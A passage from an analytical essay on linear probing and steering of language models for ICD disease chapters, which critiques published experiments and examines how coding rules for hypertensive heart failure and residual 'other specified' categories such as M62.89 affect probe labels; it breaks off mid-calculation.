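The researchers did check whether the features respond to more than disease names. For each chapter, they took the ten features with the highest AUC and counted how many fired on different kinds of text. The averages for the Qwen family were:

| Text | Features firing, out of ten |
|---|---|
| Full note from the chapter | 10.0 |
| Bare diagnosis, such as "acute myocardial infarction" | 2.0–2.7 |
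| Title of the chapter | 1.3–2.9 |
| Note from the adjacent chapter | 0.3–0.6 |
| Short sentences about geography, sports and food | 0–0.016 |

According to the paper, the 10.0 is true by construction. It can't be an ordinary firing rate, because a feature that fired on every note in its chapter and on only 6% of the notes from another would separate those two chapters with an AUC of at least 0.94. The best single features reach 0.80 to 0.92 against all the other chapters, and most of the ten must do worse than the best.

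Notes from adjacent chapters are the most useful comparison because they are similar in length and style. But "adjacent" refers to the order of the chapters in ICD-9, which doesn't measure medical similarity. For example, the chapters on infections and the respiratory system are seven places apart but overlap a great deal in practice.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues conclude from the low counts for bare diagnoses that the features respond to the clinical narrative and not to an isolated term. That may be right, but a three-word diagnosis also gives a feature far fewer chances to fire than a note of several pages. The low counts also don't remove the worry about the "Discharge Diagnosis" section, since the best single feature could be one of the two or three that do fire on names.

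The counts show that probing notes and probing names are different experiments. Park and colleagues and Sakata and colleagues used names as input, and the correct answer followed from the hierarchy alone. A note-based probe uses a long description of symptoms, tests and drugs, and the correct answer depends on a coder's decision about one hospital stay. It can succeed because cardiology notes resemble each other, even if the model's vector for "acute myocardial infarction" is far from the circulatory direction. It can also fail on names when the model represents the diseases well, because the researcher found the direction in a different kind of text. Projecting the vectors of bare disease names onto the 17 directions and counting how often the right chapter comes first would connect the two experiments, but the paper reports only the number of features that fire.

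However, the directions partly carry over to other kinds of text. The researchers applied them to patient questions without refitting. In Qwen3.5-27B, AUC was 0.815, compared with 0.868 on discharge notes, so 86% of the advantage over guessing remained. In Qwen3-8B-Base, AUC fell from 0.792 to 0.630, and only 45% of the advantage remained.

### Steering the answers

The researchers also tested whether the models use the chapter directions. They gave each model a note and the list of 17 chapters, lettered A to Q, and asked for the letter of the principal diagnosis. They then added the correct chapter's direction, multiplied by a strength of up to 100, to the last token's vector at one layer. They chose the best layer and strength on half of the notes and measured the change in the correct letter's probability on the other half. Because they always added the correct chapter's direction, the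 procedure gave the model information about the answer.

Any large change to a vector can disturb a model, so the study describes four controls:

- Random directions of the same length show what any disturbance of that size does.
- The direction of a wrong chapter shows whether a general push toward medical content is enough.
- The output vector of the correct answer letter shows whether the chapter direction simply promotes the letter "H", say, without involving the disease.
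- Directions built from notes with shuffled chapter labels show what the search procedure can produce from arbitrary groups.

In the results below, "pt" marks a Gemma model with pretraining only, and "it" marks one trained to follow instructions. All changes are in percentage points. The last column subtracts the average effect of random directions.

| Model | Layer | Starting probability | Change (95% interval) | Chapter-specific change |
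|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 23 | 37.6% | +6.85 (6.52 to 7.19) | +4.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Base | 19 | 46.5% | +5.15 (4.75 to 5.55) | +3.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | 32 | 42.2% | +6.92 (6.45 to 7.39) | +9.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 54 | 58.1% | +4.06 (3.64 to 4.47) | +5.7 |
| II-Medical-8B | 24 | 11.1% | +7.80 (6.95 to 8.67) | +6.4 |
| Gemma-3-4B-pt | 8 | 9.9% | +0.58 (0.53 to 0.62) | +4.1 |
| Gemma-3-4B-it | 8 | 44.3% | +1.54 (1.15 to 1.94) | +1.1 |
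| MedGemma-4B-it | 6 | 48.3% | +0.57 (0.30 to 0.84) | −0.3 |
| Gemma-3-27B-pt | 5 | 32.1% | +0.15 (−0.05 to 0.36) | +3.3 |
| Gemma-3-27B-it | 2 | 55.3% | +0.14 (−0.05 to 0.36) | 0.0 |
| MedGemma-27B-text-it | 11 | 49.6% | +1.93 (1.54 to 2.31) | +2.5 |

The effect is clear in the Qwen family and weak in Gemma. Vaidyanathan and colleagues describe it as positive in all eleven models, but two of the Gemma intervals include zero, and the chapter-specific change is zero or slightly negative in two models. They attribute the negative value for MedGemma-4B-it to its dictionary, which comes from a different Gemma model. This can't fully explain the result, because MedGemma-27B-text-it also uses another model's dictionary and shows one of the larger effects in its family.

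The last column overstates the effect of the chapter directions in the two pretrained Gemma models. In Gemma-3-27B-pt, the chapter direction raised the correct letter's probability by only 0.15 points, while random directions lowered it by 3.2, so most of the chapter-specific 3.3 points comes from the drop caused by random directions. A random vector may lower the probability simply because it is unlike anything the model normally computes, whereas a chapter direction is made of features that occur in real notes. Directions from shuffled labels would be a fairer comparison because they consist of the same features, but the paper gives no figures for them.

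The answer letters do not explain the effect. In Qwen3-8B-Base, the chapter directions had a cosine of 0.003 with the letters' output vectors, and adding those vectors did not have the same effect. Figures for the wrong-chapter control appear only in a related experiment, where three models wrote free-text diagnoses for 1,624 notes. Steering toward the correct chapter added 1.1, 1.2 and 2.3 correct diagnoses per hundred notes (p = 0.047, 0.080 and 0.001). Random directions did not help, and steering toward a wrong chapter made the answers worse.

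Plain differences of averages steered poorly. In Qwen3-8B-Base, they raised the correct letter's probability by at most 0.3 points, compared with 3.8 for the SAE directions at the same layer. Sakata and colleagues also got weak results when they used the average child vector as the parent's direction. In Llama 3.1 8B, its accuracy was 0.40 and its causality 0.16, well below their own method. A null result from simple averages is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks a category.

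Steering works best at different layers from those where the chapters are easiest to read. In Qwen3-8B-Base, the correct letter's probability moved by 28.3 points between the weakest and strongest injection at some layers, but by only 2.2 points around the layer with the highest AUC. AUC was nearly the same at both. The best layers for steering were about 60% to 85% of the way through the Qwen models. Vaidyanathan and colleagues suggest that this is where a model turns its internal result into an answer. Their explanation doesn't fit Gemma, where the best layers were between 2 and 11, near the start of the network.

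II-Medical-8B's vectors also held information about the correct chapter that a test of its answers alone would have missed. The model gave the same letter for about 98% of the notes and scored 6.2%, barely above the 5.9% expected from guessing. Yet just before the answer, its vectors separated the correct chapter from the others more clearly than those of any other model.

### Chapters and medical specialties

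Vaidyanathan and colleagues compare the chapters to hospital departments, and one of their experiments supports the comparison. They told ten of the models to act as a specialist in the field that matched the note. This instruction moved the models' vectors toward the correct chapter's direction and raised accuracy by 2.9 to 11.2 points. Accuracy rose for 15 or 16 of the 17 chapters in each Qwen model tested. In Qwen3-8B-Base, naming a random medical specialty instead had no detectable effect on the vectors.

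Chapters and departments don't match perfectly. Orthopedic surgeons routinely treat fractures, for example, but ICD classifies them as injuries. When the researchers wanted orthopedic conversations that fit the musculoskeletal chapter for a separate study with two clinical raters, they had to leave out fractures, as well as gout, which ICD classifies as an endocrine disease. If a model's vectors group fractures with other bone problems, scoring a probe on ICD chapters counts that grouping as an error.

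The raters compared pairs of answers from Qwen3.5-27B. They preferred the answer with more activity along the musculoskeletal direction in 55.7% of 194 judgments, which is compatible with chance (p = 0.13). They preferred it in 76% of judgments on the quarter of pairs with the largest difference in activity. This suggests that the direction is related to answer quality when the difference is large, but the result covers only one chapter and two raters.

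### Separate categories and nested ones

The study is good evidence that broad medical specialties correspond to linear directions, at least in the Qwen models. But it doesn't test whether the models represent ICD's hierarchy, because all 17 categories are on the same level.

The formula for v_C couldn't reveal a parent anyway. Suppose the average note in chapter C has the vector p + r_C, where p is common to all disease notes and r_C is what the chapter adds. Subtracting the average of the notes outside C gives

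v_C = (p + r_C) − (p + r̄) = r_C − r̄

where r̄ is the average addition of the other chapters. The common part p, which would represent the parent "disease", cancels out. So v_C is closer to a refinement vector than to a concept vector, and there is no parent vector to compare it with.

The same notes could support a real test of nesting. In ICD-9-CM, ischemic heart disease (410–414) is a block within the circulatory chapter (390–459). The parent vector would be the average vector for circulatory notes minus the average for all other notes. The refinement vector would be the average for ischemic notes minus the average for circulatory notes, using different patients in these two averages so that no note counts in both. If hierarchical orthogonality holds, the parent and refinement vectors should be at right angles. Repeating the calculation with randomly chosen groups of circulatory notes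 in place of the ischemic notes would give a baseline for how close to a right angle the vectors come without a real subcategory.

Success at one level doesn't guarantee success at the next. In tests by Sakata and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B's vectors placed the Chinese city of Leping wrongly in India but correctly in Asia. They also placed the dolphin correctly among the cetaceans but the cetaceans wrongly among the fish.

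For ICD codes, Song, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *SMI*, tested several levels of the hierarchy using only the names. They measured how often BioBERT, a small language model trained on biomedical papers, placed a child concept's name closer to its true parent than to unrelated concepts. The upper levels of their hierarchy come from a separate grouping of ICD codes, the Clinical Classifications Software. Accuracy was 85.1% at the coarsest level and 58.6% at the finest, and they call the latter near random. Accuracy was also lower for codes that are rare in patient records. BioBERT is far smaller than the Qwen and Gemma models, so these results may not apply to them. But if a newer model follows the same pattern, a test on chapters alone would miss the levels where it fails.

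Song and colleagues also compared refinement vectors in ICD-9. The vectors had an average cosine of 0.655 when two child codes added the same modifier, such as a complication, to their parents, and 0.080 when the modifiers differed. This looks like the linear structure that the WordNet tests were designed to find. However, codes with the same modifier often share the words for it, which could produce much of the alignment.

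## Hypertensive heart failure, a category made by a coding rule

A common objection to ICD labels is that billing, rather than medicine, decides how the codes group diseases. If so, a probe scored on ICD categories would partly test whether a language model knows how American hospitals get paid. The objection is easier to judge for a single category than for whole chapters. Hypertensive heart failure (I11.0) is a good choice because a 2016 change to American coding rules moved most heart failure patients into it and closely related codes within about a year.

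### The presumed link

In heart failure, the heart pumps too weakly to meet the body's needs. Long-standing high blood pressure (hypertension) is one cause. ICD-10-CM has a category for heart failure (I50), a code for ordinary hypertension (I10), and combination codes for patients with both. CDC's guidelines define a combination code as a single code for two diagnoses, or for a diagnosis with a manifestation or complication. I11.0 covers hypertensive heart disease with heart failure, and I13.0 and I13.2 add chronic kidney disease.

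Because these titles contain the word "with", coders presume that hypertension caused the heart failure unless the record shows otherwise. They presume the same link between hypertension and chronic kidney disease. They do not presume that sepsis caused organ failure, so a coder who cannot tell whether it did has to ask the doctor.

A second rule sets the order of the codes. The official list has a "code first" note under I50, reproduced in HCC Buddy's *FY2027 ICD-10-CM reference*, that puts I11.0 or I13 ahead of the I50 code. When heart failure is the reason for a hospital stay, the hypertensive code is therefore the principal diagnosis. The I50 code, which gives the type of heart failure, comes later, so a study that keeps only the first code loses it.

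Consider three patients who arrive with the same breathlessness and swollen legs and get the same treatment. All three have had hypertension for years.

| Patient | Difference in the record | First code | Other codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The doctor gives no cause for the heart failure | I11.0 | I50.9 |
| B | The doctor writes that hypertension did not cause it | I50.9 | I10 |
| C | As for A, plus stage 3 chronic kidney disease | I13.0 | I50.9, N18.30 |

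The separate codes for patient B follow the advice of FPM, a journal for family doctors. Patients A and B may have identical hearts, but ICD files A under hypertensive diseases and B under other forms of heart disease. Both blocks are in the circulatory chapter, so the difference would not affect a probe for chapters. A probe for blocks would have to detect one sentence that is in B's record but not in A's.

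Before October 1, 2016, patient A would have had the same codes as patient B, because coders could use I11.0 only if the doctor had linked the two conditions. DecisionHealth's *Monitor the pulse of heart failure coding, avoid ADRs & case-mix losses* calls the new rule "a complete turnaround". In ICD10monitor's *"Assumptive" Coding for Heart Disease*, a coder objects to presuming a cause that no doctor has documented.

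Canonico and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Shift in Prevalence of Heart Failure Diagnoses and Comorbidities*, cite Medicare claims in which the hypertensive codes rose from 26% of heart failure codes in 2016 to 84% in 2017 and 90% in 2018. Patients' hearts cannot have changed quickly enough to explain that rise. The researchers found a similar share, 85% to 90%, among about 75,000 heart failure stays in two American hospital systems from 2018 to 2022.

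The international version of ICD-10 has the same hypertensive categories, but other countries don't necessarily use them. Soltani, Bradley and colleagues (2024), in *Identification of heart failure hospitalization from NHS Digital data*, examined 504 patients of a heart center in Manchester, England. More than half had hypertension, and 252 had at least one code that English analysts use to find heart failure. None had I11.0, I13.0 or I13.2. A model trained on both American and English records would learn from inconsistent uses of these categories.

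### A combination code as a sum of two directions

A simple model shows what a probe can learn from such a category. Suppose a language model represents hypertension by a vector h and heart failure by a vector f, both of length 1 and at right angles, and adds them for a patient with both conditions. A probe with the weights h + f then gives these scores:

- Neither condition: 0
- Hypertension alone: (h + f) · h = 1
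- Heart failure alone: (h + f) · f = 1
- Both: (h + f) · (h + f) = 2

A threshold of 1.5 picks out the combination perfectly, although the model has no separate concept of hypertensive heart failure. The vector contains no information about cause, so patients A and B both score 2.

The combination also passes the test of hierarchical orthogonality. ICD places I11.0 under hypertensive disease, which has the vector h, so the refinement vector is (h + f) − h = f, which is perpendicular to h. If the code were under heart failure instead, the refinement vector would be (h + f) − f = h, which is perpendicular to f. The combination passes under either parent, so a success would not show that ICD's placement is right.

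### A probe on ten frequent codes

Liu, Zhang and colleagues included hypertensive heart failure in *A General Multimodal Probing Framework for Data Fusion and Prediction*, their probing study of June 2026. They took the ten most frequent principal diagnosis codes among the ICD-10 admissions in MIMIC-IV, which gave them 13,645 admissions, and merged the codes into seven categories. They trained a linear probe on 70% of the admissions and tested it on 2,047 others. The last column shows the share of each category's test cases that the probe got right:

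| Category | Codes | Admissions | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infection-related | Sepsis (A41.9), urinary tract infection (N39.0) | 4,326 | 96.2% |
| Hypertensive heart failure | I11.0, I13.0 | 2,902 | 83.0% |
| Cardiovascular event | Heart attack (I21.4), unspecified chest pain (R07.9) | 2,241 | 90.5% |
| Chemotherapy encounter | Z51.11 | 2,163 | 96.9% |
| Acute kidney failure | N17.9 | 1,596 | 66.3% |
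| Major depression | F32.9 | 368 | 96.4% |
| Alcohol intoxication | F10.129 | 49 | 42.9% (3 of 7) |

No code from I50 was in the top ten, probably because the coding rules assign so few patients to that category. The probe therefore never had to distinguish hypertensive heart failure from other kinds, and its 83% measures only how well it recognizes heart failure.

The seven categories are not branches of ICD either. Sepsis is in the chapter on infections, urinary tract infection in the genitourinary chapter, and unspecified chest pain in the chapter on symptoms. "Chemotherapy encounter" isn't a disease. When a cancer patient comes in for chemotherapy, the record lists this code first and the code for the cancer second.

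Each input contained up to 3,000 characters of text drawn from the patient's age, sex, drugs, laboratory results and parts of the discharge note. Unlike the experiment on ICD-9 chapters, this one left out the "Discharge Diagnosis" section. The main model was MedGemma-27B, which has 62 layers. At the last layer, the probe's strict accuracy, which counts only exact matches, was 88.9%. Its "medical" accuracy, which also counts as correct any confusion between hypertensive heart failure and either cardiovascular events or acute kidney failure, was 91.8%. Across six models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, strict accuracy ranged only from 87.7% to 89.3%.

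Medical accuracy changed little with depth:

| Layer | All data | Drugs, laboratory results, age and sex | Notes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88.4% | 85.6% | 86.8% |
| 16 | 91.7% | 87.2% | 89.7% |
| 31 | 90.8% | 86.7% | 89.9% |
| 47 | 91.5% | 86.6% | 91.0% |
| 62 | 91.8% | 89.3% | 91.3% |

The 88% at the second layer again fits a lexical shortcut. To test for one, Liu and colleagues masked every word or phrase that revealed a diagnosis, such as "sepsis" or "heart failure", about 93,000 in total across 96.5% of the admissions. After they retrained the probe, its strict accuracy barely changed, from 88.9% to 89.1%. With notes alone, it fell by one percentage point.

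The probe thus doesn't need the names of the diagnoses, but that doesn't show that it needs a language model. A standard classifier that only weighs word frequencies reached 88.7% on the same text, and 88.1% after the names were masked. Removing the names therefore doesn't remove the lexical shortcut, presumably because mentions of diuretics, heart enzymes and chemotherapy drugs identify their categories almost as well.

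Liu and colleagues report that the probe beat the word counter by 8.3 points in macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of the seven categories with equal weight. A small category can therefore shift the average substantially. The alcohol category had seven test cases, and the probe identified three. If it had no false positives there, its F1 for that category was 0.6. If the word counter identified none of the seven cases, that category alone would add 0.6/7, or 8.6 points, to the gap, so it could account for the probe's whole advantage.

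### Kidney failure, infection and credit for related errors

Most of the probe's errors involved patients who could easily have had two of the conditions. Of the 240 test patients labeled with acute kidney failure, the probe assigned 64 to infection and 12 to hypertensive heart failure. Of the 435 labeled with hypertensive heart failure, it assigned 38 to infection and 23 to cardiovascular events.

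The coding rules probably explain this. If a patient arrives with sepsis that has damaged the kidneys, CDC's guidelines require the coder to list the infection first and the kidney failure later. If the patient has a urinary tract infection and kidney failure without sepsis, the order depends on the reason for the admission. If both conditions account for it equally, the coder can list either first, as under the ICD-9 rules. Liu and colleagues don't report the patients' other codes, so it is unclear how many of the 64 also had an infection. This would be easy to check because MIMIC lists every code for each stay.

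Accepting "clinically related" errors as correct is a concession that the official label is not always the only reasonable answer. This applies to about 60 of the 228 strict errors, and much depends on which pairs count as related. Confusing infection and kidney failure, the most common mistake, still counts as an error, although the coding rules themselves provide for organ damage from sepsis. But if the probe predicts heart failure for a patient with chest pain and a healthy heart, the prediction counts as correct.

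In a second experiment, on the older MIMIC-III with its ICD-9 codes, the researchers accepted six of the 21 possible pairs instead of two. Accuracy rose from 74.2% under the strict rule to 88.8% under the medical one, so more than half of the strict rule's errors counted as correct. It would be fairer to accept a prediction if the predicted condition appears anywhere among the patient's codes, because the result would then depend on the patient and not on a list of related categories.

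### Five influences on the label

The billing objection runs together several influences on an ICD label:

| Influence | Effect on heart failure |
|---|---|
| WHO's hierarchy | Separates hypertensive heart disease (I11) from heart failure (I50) |
| American additions | Divide I50 by how the heart's pumping fails, and I13 by stage of kidney disease |
| Coding rules | Presume that hypertension is the cause, and put I11.0 or I13 before I50 |
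| Payment | Gives hospitals a reason to document some conditions more fully, and to prefer some permitted codes |
| Groupings for analysis or payment | Merge codes to suit a purpose, as Liu and colleagues did |

Payment explains little of the split between patients A and B. The jump in hypertensive codes coincided with a new coding rule, and the scheme that Medicare uses to adjust payments to private health plans can put both patients in the same group. According to the vendor RapidClaims, group 226 of that scheme, which covers heart failure other than end-stage and acute cases, includes both I11.0 and unspecified heart failure (I50.9). Hospital payment uses other groups, so an incentive may still exist there. Payers also help to enforce the coding rule. DecisionHealth warned coders that using I10 for a patient like A could prompt a demand for extra documentation.

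Canonico and colleagues found that among patients with the hypertensive heart failure codes, 100% had a diagnosis of hypertension in one hospital system but only 38% to 39% did in the other. They suspect that billing habits explain the difference. But a combination code already includes the hypertension, so a coder who follows the rules has no reason to add I10, the separate code for hypertension. The lower figure may simply reflect how the researchers counted.

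### How often the codes are wrong

Checking the codes' accuracy requires people to read the records. In Soltani and colleagues' study, a team led by a heart failure specialist reviewed the records of all 504 patients without seeing the codes and decided who had been in the hospital for heart failure. The reviewers confirmed four (17%) of the 23 patients with an I50 code in first place. They found ten true cases in total, so first-place I50 codes identified 40% of them (95% confidence interval 12% to 74%).

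These poor figures reflect how the study defined and selected cases, not careless coding. With a broader set of heart failure codes, 33 first-listed diagnoses were false positives, and 26 of those were from planned admissions for a procedure, mostly to implant or revise a heart device. Heart failure may well have been the reason for the device. The coders had recorded the disease behind the procedure, while the reviewers were looking for stays in which doctors treated the symptoms of heart failure. The study also excluded anyone with an earlier heart failure admission, which made true cases rare and false positives relatively common, so its 17% would not carry over to MIMIC.

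Neither Soltani and colleagues nor Canonico and colleagues measured how often payment changed a code, so the billing objection is plausible in general but has no number for heart failure. This matters for probes because wrong labels limit the score. If 10% of the test labels were wrong, a model that made no mistakes would score 90%. Liu and colleagues' probe got 11% wrong, but without an error rate for their labels, we can't attribute all of those errors to the model.

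### Clinical Classifications Software as a substitute

Researchers who distrust ICD's groupings can use someone else's. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality developed the Clinical Classifications Software (CCS), which sorts ICD codes into a much smaller number of categories for analysis. Song and colleagues use it in *SMI*, and so do Li, Li and Song (2026), in *HCOE*. Both papers build the same five-level hierarchy, with three levels from CCS and two from ICD. Their example is type 2 diabetes with kidney complications:

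1. Endocrine disease (CCS major category 3)
2. Diabetes mellitus with complication (CCS subcategory 3.3)
3. Diabetes mellitus with complication (CCS category 50)
4. Type 2 diabetes mellitus (ICD category E11)
5. Type 2 diabetes mellitus with kidney complications (ICD code E11.2)

This path has two faults as ground truth. Levels 2 and 3 have the same name, so any model that compares names will match them. The path also places type 2 diabetes (E11) under diabetes with complications, even though E11 includes E11.9, type 2 diabetes without complications. CCS avoids this error by grouping the detailed codes directly. The error appears when researchers insert ICD's three-character categories between the CCS groups and the detailed codes and allow each category only one parent.

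CCS also separates patients A and B, because it has one category for hypertension with complications and another for heart failure that is explicitly "nonhypertensive". The two lowest levels of the hierarchy still come from ICD, so replacing the levels above them doesn't fix the problem at the finest level, where BioBERT did worst in Song and colleagues' test.

The methods with the better results in the two papers take the hierarchy as an input. SMI adds up the vectors of a code and all its ancestors. HCOE trains a new set of vectors in a curved space, which has more room for branching trees. Li and colleagues then tested HCOE on PheCodes, a different grouping of ICD codes, where it reached an F1 of 80.6%, against 69.9% for unmodified BioBERT. This suggests that CCS includes relations that another group of experts also recognized, though both groupings start from the same ICD codes. The result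 doesn't show that a language model learned those relations by itself. For a probe on broad disease groups, CCS is a reasonable alternative to ICD's blocks, but its links need the same checking.

### The case for the category

Hypertensive heart failure is used as a category outside American billing, and was not invented for it. *Analysis of the Larissa Heart Failure Risk Score* lists several ICD-9 codes for it, such as 402.91. *Heart failure quantified by underlying cause and multiple cause of death* examined Brazilian death certificates from 2006 to 2016. Among the roughly 1.07 million that mentioned heart failure, hypertensive heart failure (I11.0) was the underlying cause in 121,289, second only to congestive heart failure (I50.0).

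The category also makes medical sense. According to *Cardiovascular-Kidney-Metabolic Syndrome*, hypertensive heart disease is a more advanced stage than hypertension alone, reached when years of high blood pressure have damaged the heart, most often by thickening its muscle. A model with good medical knowledge could well represent it as a distinct condition.

But that description applies to patients whose records show that high blood pressure harmed the heart, and the American rule requires no such evidence. Patients with I11.0 reliably share hypertension and heart failure, but not the cause that the code's title implies. If a probe finds no direction for that cause, the result may accurately reflect the patients.

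One remedy is to merge the codes. The US government's health target *Reduce heart failure hospitalizations in adults* counts I11.0, I13.0, I13.2 and most of I50 together, which puts patients A, B and C back into one group. A probe on the merged group would be mostly unaffected by the 2016 rule, but it would no longer test ICD's hierarchy, because ICD gives these codes different parents.

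## The residual category "Other specified disorders of muscle"

Patients with the code for hypertensive heart failure at least have two conditions in common. Patients in a residual category, which takes whatever its siblings leave out, may share nothing beyond what the parent category already implies. Even everyday complaints can sit below such categories. Yuan and colleagues illustrate the ICD-10-CM hierarchy with a back spasm, whose path runs through two of them:

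| Code | Title |
|---|---|
| M00–M99 | Diseases of the musculoskeletal system and connective tissue |
| M60–M63 | Disorders of muscles |
| M62 | **Other** disorders of muscle |
| M62.8 | **Other specified** disorders of muscle |
| M62.83 | Muscle spasm |
| M62.830 | Muscle spasm of back |

M62 is "other" because the same block has separate categories for inflamed muscle (M60) and for calcium or bone in muscle (M61). M62.8 is "other specified" because M62 already has codes for contracture, wasting and a few other disorders. RapidClaims' *M62.830 Muscle spasm of back*, a vendor's copy of the list for fiscal year 2026, shows six children of M62.8. Five are specific conditions: generalized muscle weakness, rhabdomyolysis (the breakdown of muscle tissue), muscle spasm, sarcopenia (loss of muscle, usually with age) and dysfunction of a muscle group in the lower back. The sixth, M62.89, has the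 same title as its parent, "Other specified disorders of muscle".

M62.8 therefore mostly contains well-defined disorders, and M62.89 holds the rest. According to RapidClaims' *M62.89 Other specified disorders of muscle*, the official index lists amyotonia (a lack of muscle tone) and scars in muscle under this code. These two conditions have little in common except that both affect muscle.

### Other, unspecified and not elsewhere classified

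Under CDC's rules, an "other specified" code is for a record that gives a detail for which ICD has no code, and an "unspecified" code is for a record that gives too little detail. If the doctor writes "scar in the calf muscle", the coder uses M62.89. If the doctor writes only "muscle disorder", the code is M62.9, "Disorder of muscle, unspecified". The second patient could have any muscle disorder, including one with its own code, so M62.9 reflects the record's lack of detail more than the patient's condition. Some categories have no unspecified code, so their "other specified" code covers both situations.

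CDC uses the abbreviation NEC ("not elsewhere classified") for "other specified" and NOS ("not otherwise specified") for "unspecified". In a code title, however, NEC can refer to the whole classification, not just the neighboring codes. The limits of M62.5, "Muscle wasting and atrophy, not elsewhere classified", therefore depend on every other place where ICD puts muscle wasting. One of its codes, M62.5A9, adds "back, unspecified level", so it is both residual and unspecified. The limits of M62.89 also depend on distant codes, because notes on M62 exclude muscle disease due to alcohol or drugs, which ICD places in the chapter on the nervous system, and cramps, which it places among the symptoms.

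Outside ICD, the meaning of "other" is even less fixed. Nationellt system för kunskapsstyrning's *Ospecificerat och annan vid urval Snomed CT* (2022), a Swedish guide to using SNOMED CT in forms, points out that in a list of kidney, spleen, liver and "other", the last option could mean anything except those three, though readers usually assume it means another organ. *Terminology binding with SNOMED CT to bridge differences in information structures* describes two cancer report forms where clinicians would choose "other breast surgery" on one and "not specified" on the other in the same situation. One form's makers linked their option to a SNOMED CT value for missing information, and the other's linked theirs to the parent concept, "Operation on breast".

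The share of ICD-10-CM codes that are residual is hard to find. Fung, Xu and Bodenreider (2020), in *The new International Classification of Diseases 11th edition*, counted 71,932 lowest-level codes in the 2019 version but gave no separate figure for residual ones. Two of the eight lowest-level codes under M62.8 are residual (M62.89 and M62.838, "Other muscle spasm"). Wan, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Development of the International Classification of Diseases Ontology (ICDO)*, give a rough idea of actual use by listing 28 kidney-related codes recorded for COVID-19 patients in five countries. Two codes with "other" in their titles account for 40 of the 853 cases (5%), and five whose titles leave something unspecified account for 315 (37%), so vague records were a much bigger problem in that sample than diseases without a code.

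### A category that shrinks when a sibling arrives

A residual category R is the parent P minus its named children S₁ to S_k:

R = P − (S₁ ∪ S₂ ∪ … ∪ S_k)

If the editors add another child category, S_(k+1), the residual shrinks from R to R − S_(k+1), even though its title and code stay the same. Until sarcopenia got its own code, M62.84, in 2016, a coder could reasonably put it in M62.89, but doing so afterwards was a mistake. "Other specified disorders of muscle" therefore covers different sets of diseases in records from 2015 and 2017.

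Adding sibling categories can shrink a residual category considerably. *Pediatric Clinical Classification System for use in Canadian inpatient settings* (Gill, Thavam and colleagues, 2022) reports a comparison of two groupings applied to the same American hospital data on children. Under the Clinical Classifications Software, the group "miscellaneous mental health disorders" had 13,261 hospital encounters. The second grouping had separate groups for anorexia nervosa (4,709 encounters), conversion disorder (2,979) and bulimia nervosa (216), which left 5,357 in the miscellaneous group, about 60% fewer.

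Specialists in medical vocabularies have objected to such categories for decades. In *Desiderata for Controlled Medical Vocabularies in the Twenty-First Century*, an influential list of requirements from 1998, Cimino asks vocabulary makers to reject "not elsewhere classified" (NEC) terms altogether. Such a term can only be defined by exclusion, he argues, so its meaning depends on all the other terms and changes as the vocabulary grows. That conflicts with another requirement on the list, that a concept's meaning must never change once it is created. Cimino's example for that requirement, "non-A-non-B hepatitis", is itself a residual category. Renaming it "hepatitis C" after the hepatitis C virus was discovered would have changed its meaning, because a patient who received the old diagnosis in 1980 did not necessarily have hepatitis C.

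SNOMED CT follows this advice. SNOMED International's *Medical Vocabularies* gives the same reason for banning NEC terms. SNOMED International's *Out of Scope* says that requesters should expect a refusal for new concepts such as "Chronic hepatitis, not elsewhere classified" or "Mental disorder, not otherwise specified".

Wan and colleagues built the ICD Ontology to repair ICD itself. An ontology defines each term by its logical relations to others, so that software can reason about them, and theirs covers over 900 ICD terms. They regard an "other specified" class as a logical error. Their remedy is to move its contents up to the parent class and keep the empty class, marked obsolete, so that old data can still be converted. But they allow exceptions where the class has a specific meaning, and "other acute kidney failure" (N17.8) still appears as an ordinary class in their hierarchy, even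 though they call it poorly defined and would prefer to name the conditions it covers.

They are more lenient toward "unspecified" codes, arguing that these offer more detail than the parent. This is hard to accept, because "Acute kidney failure, unspecified" covers exactly the same diseases as "acute kidney failure". When Fung and colleagues matched ICD-10 to ICD-11, they ignored the word "unspecified" because it added no meaning, and so treated "Typhoid fever" and "Typhoid fever, unspecified" as equivalent.

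Statisticians can fairly reply that a count has to include everyone. Without M62.89, a patient with a muscle scar would either be missing from ICD statistics or be counted under a disease that the patient doesn't have. Harrison, Weber and colleagues (2021) explain in *ICD-11* that the designers of the newest version dealt with this conflict by keeping residual categories out of the underlying database, the Foundation, which has about 80,000 entries that may have several parents. The designers add residual categories only when they derive a statistical classification from the Foundation. For example, ICD-11 has DD50.Y for other specified hernias outside the abdominal wall and DD50.Z for unspecified ones.

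Harrison and colleagues also acknowledge that residual categories have meaning only within a particular classification. This matters for probing because a language model could learn a great deal about muscle disease and still have no basis for grouping muscle scars with poor muscle tone, unless it had also learned the ICD list.

### How a probe finds a category with no direction

A linear probe can nevertheless identify a residual category perfectly. Suppose that a model represents "muscle disorder" by a vector p and adds a further vector for each particular disorder: s₁ to s_k for the disorders with their own codes, and r₁ to r_m for the leftover ones. Let all these vectors have length 1 and be at right angles, and let diseases outside the block have no component along any of them. A probe with the weights

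w = p − s₁ − s₂ − … − s_k

then gives these scores:

- Disease outside the block: 0
- Named muscle disorder: (p + s_i) · w = 1 − 1 = 0
- Leftover muscle disorder: (p + r_j) · w = 1

A threshold of 0.5 separates the leftover disorders from everything else, although no direction in the model represents the leftover category. The probe identifies them by detecting muscle disorders and subtracting the ones that have their own codes. It would work equally well for an invented category such as "muscle disorders other than spasm and rhabdomyolysis". If sarcopenia gets its own code, the probe will need a new term in w, even though the model hasn't changed.

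Testing the probe on new disorders doesn't expose this by itself, since a leftover disorder that was missing from the training data also scores 1. A more informative test holds out two disorders, one leftover and one named. If the residual category has no direction of its own, the probe will tend to classify both as "other", because each is represented as a muscle disorder plus features that weren't in the training data. If the leftover disorders share a direction, the probe should classify only the leftover one as "other".

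Concept vectors, which average over a category's members, run into a different problem. The average of the m leftover disorders is

p + (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_m)/m

Subtracting the parent p leaves the refinement vector, (r₁ + … + r_m)/m. Its squared length is m × 1/m² = 1/m, so its length is 1/√m. With 25 leftover disorders, the length is 0.2. The members of an ordinary category share a refinement, which averaging preserves, so the length of that category's refinement vector stays near 1.

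With exact vectors, the residual category passes the test of hierarchical orthogonality, because each r_j is perpendicular to p. But a small error matters far more when the refinement vector is short. Suppose the estimate of the child's vector is 10% too long in the direction of p, which adds 0.1p to the refinement vector. The cosine with the parent then becomes

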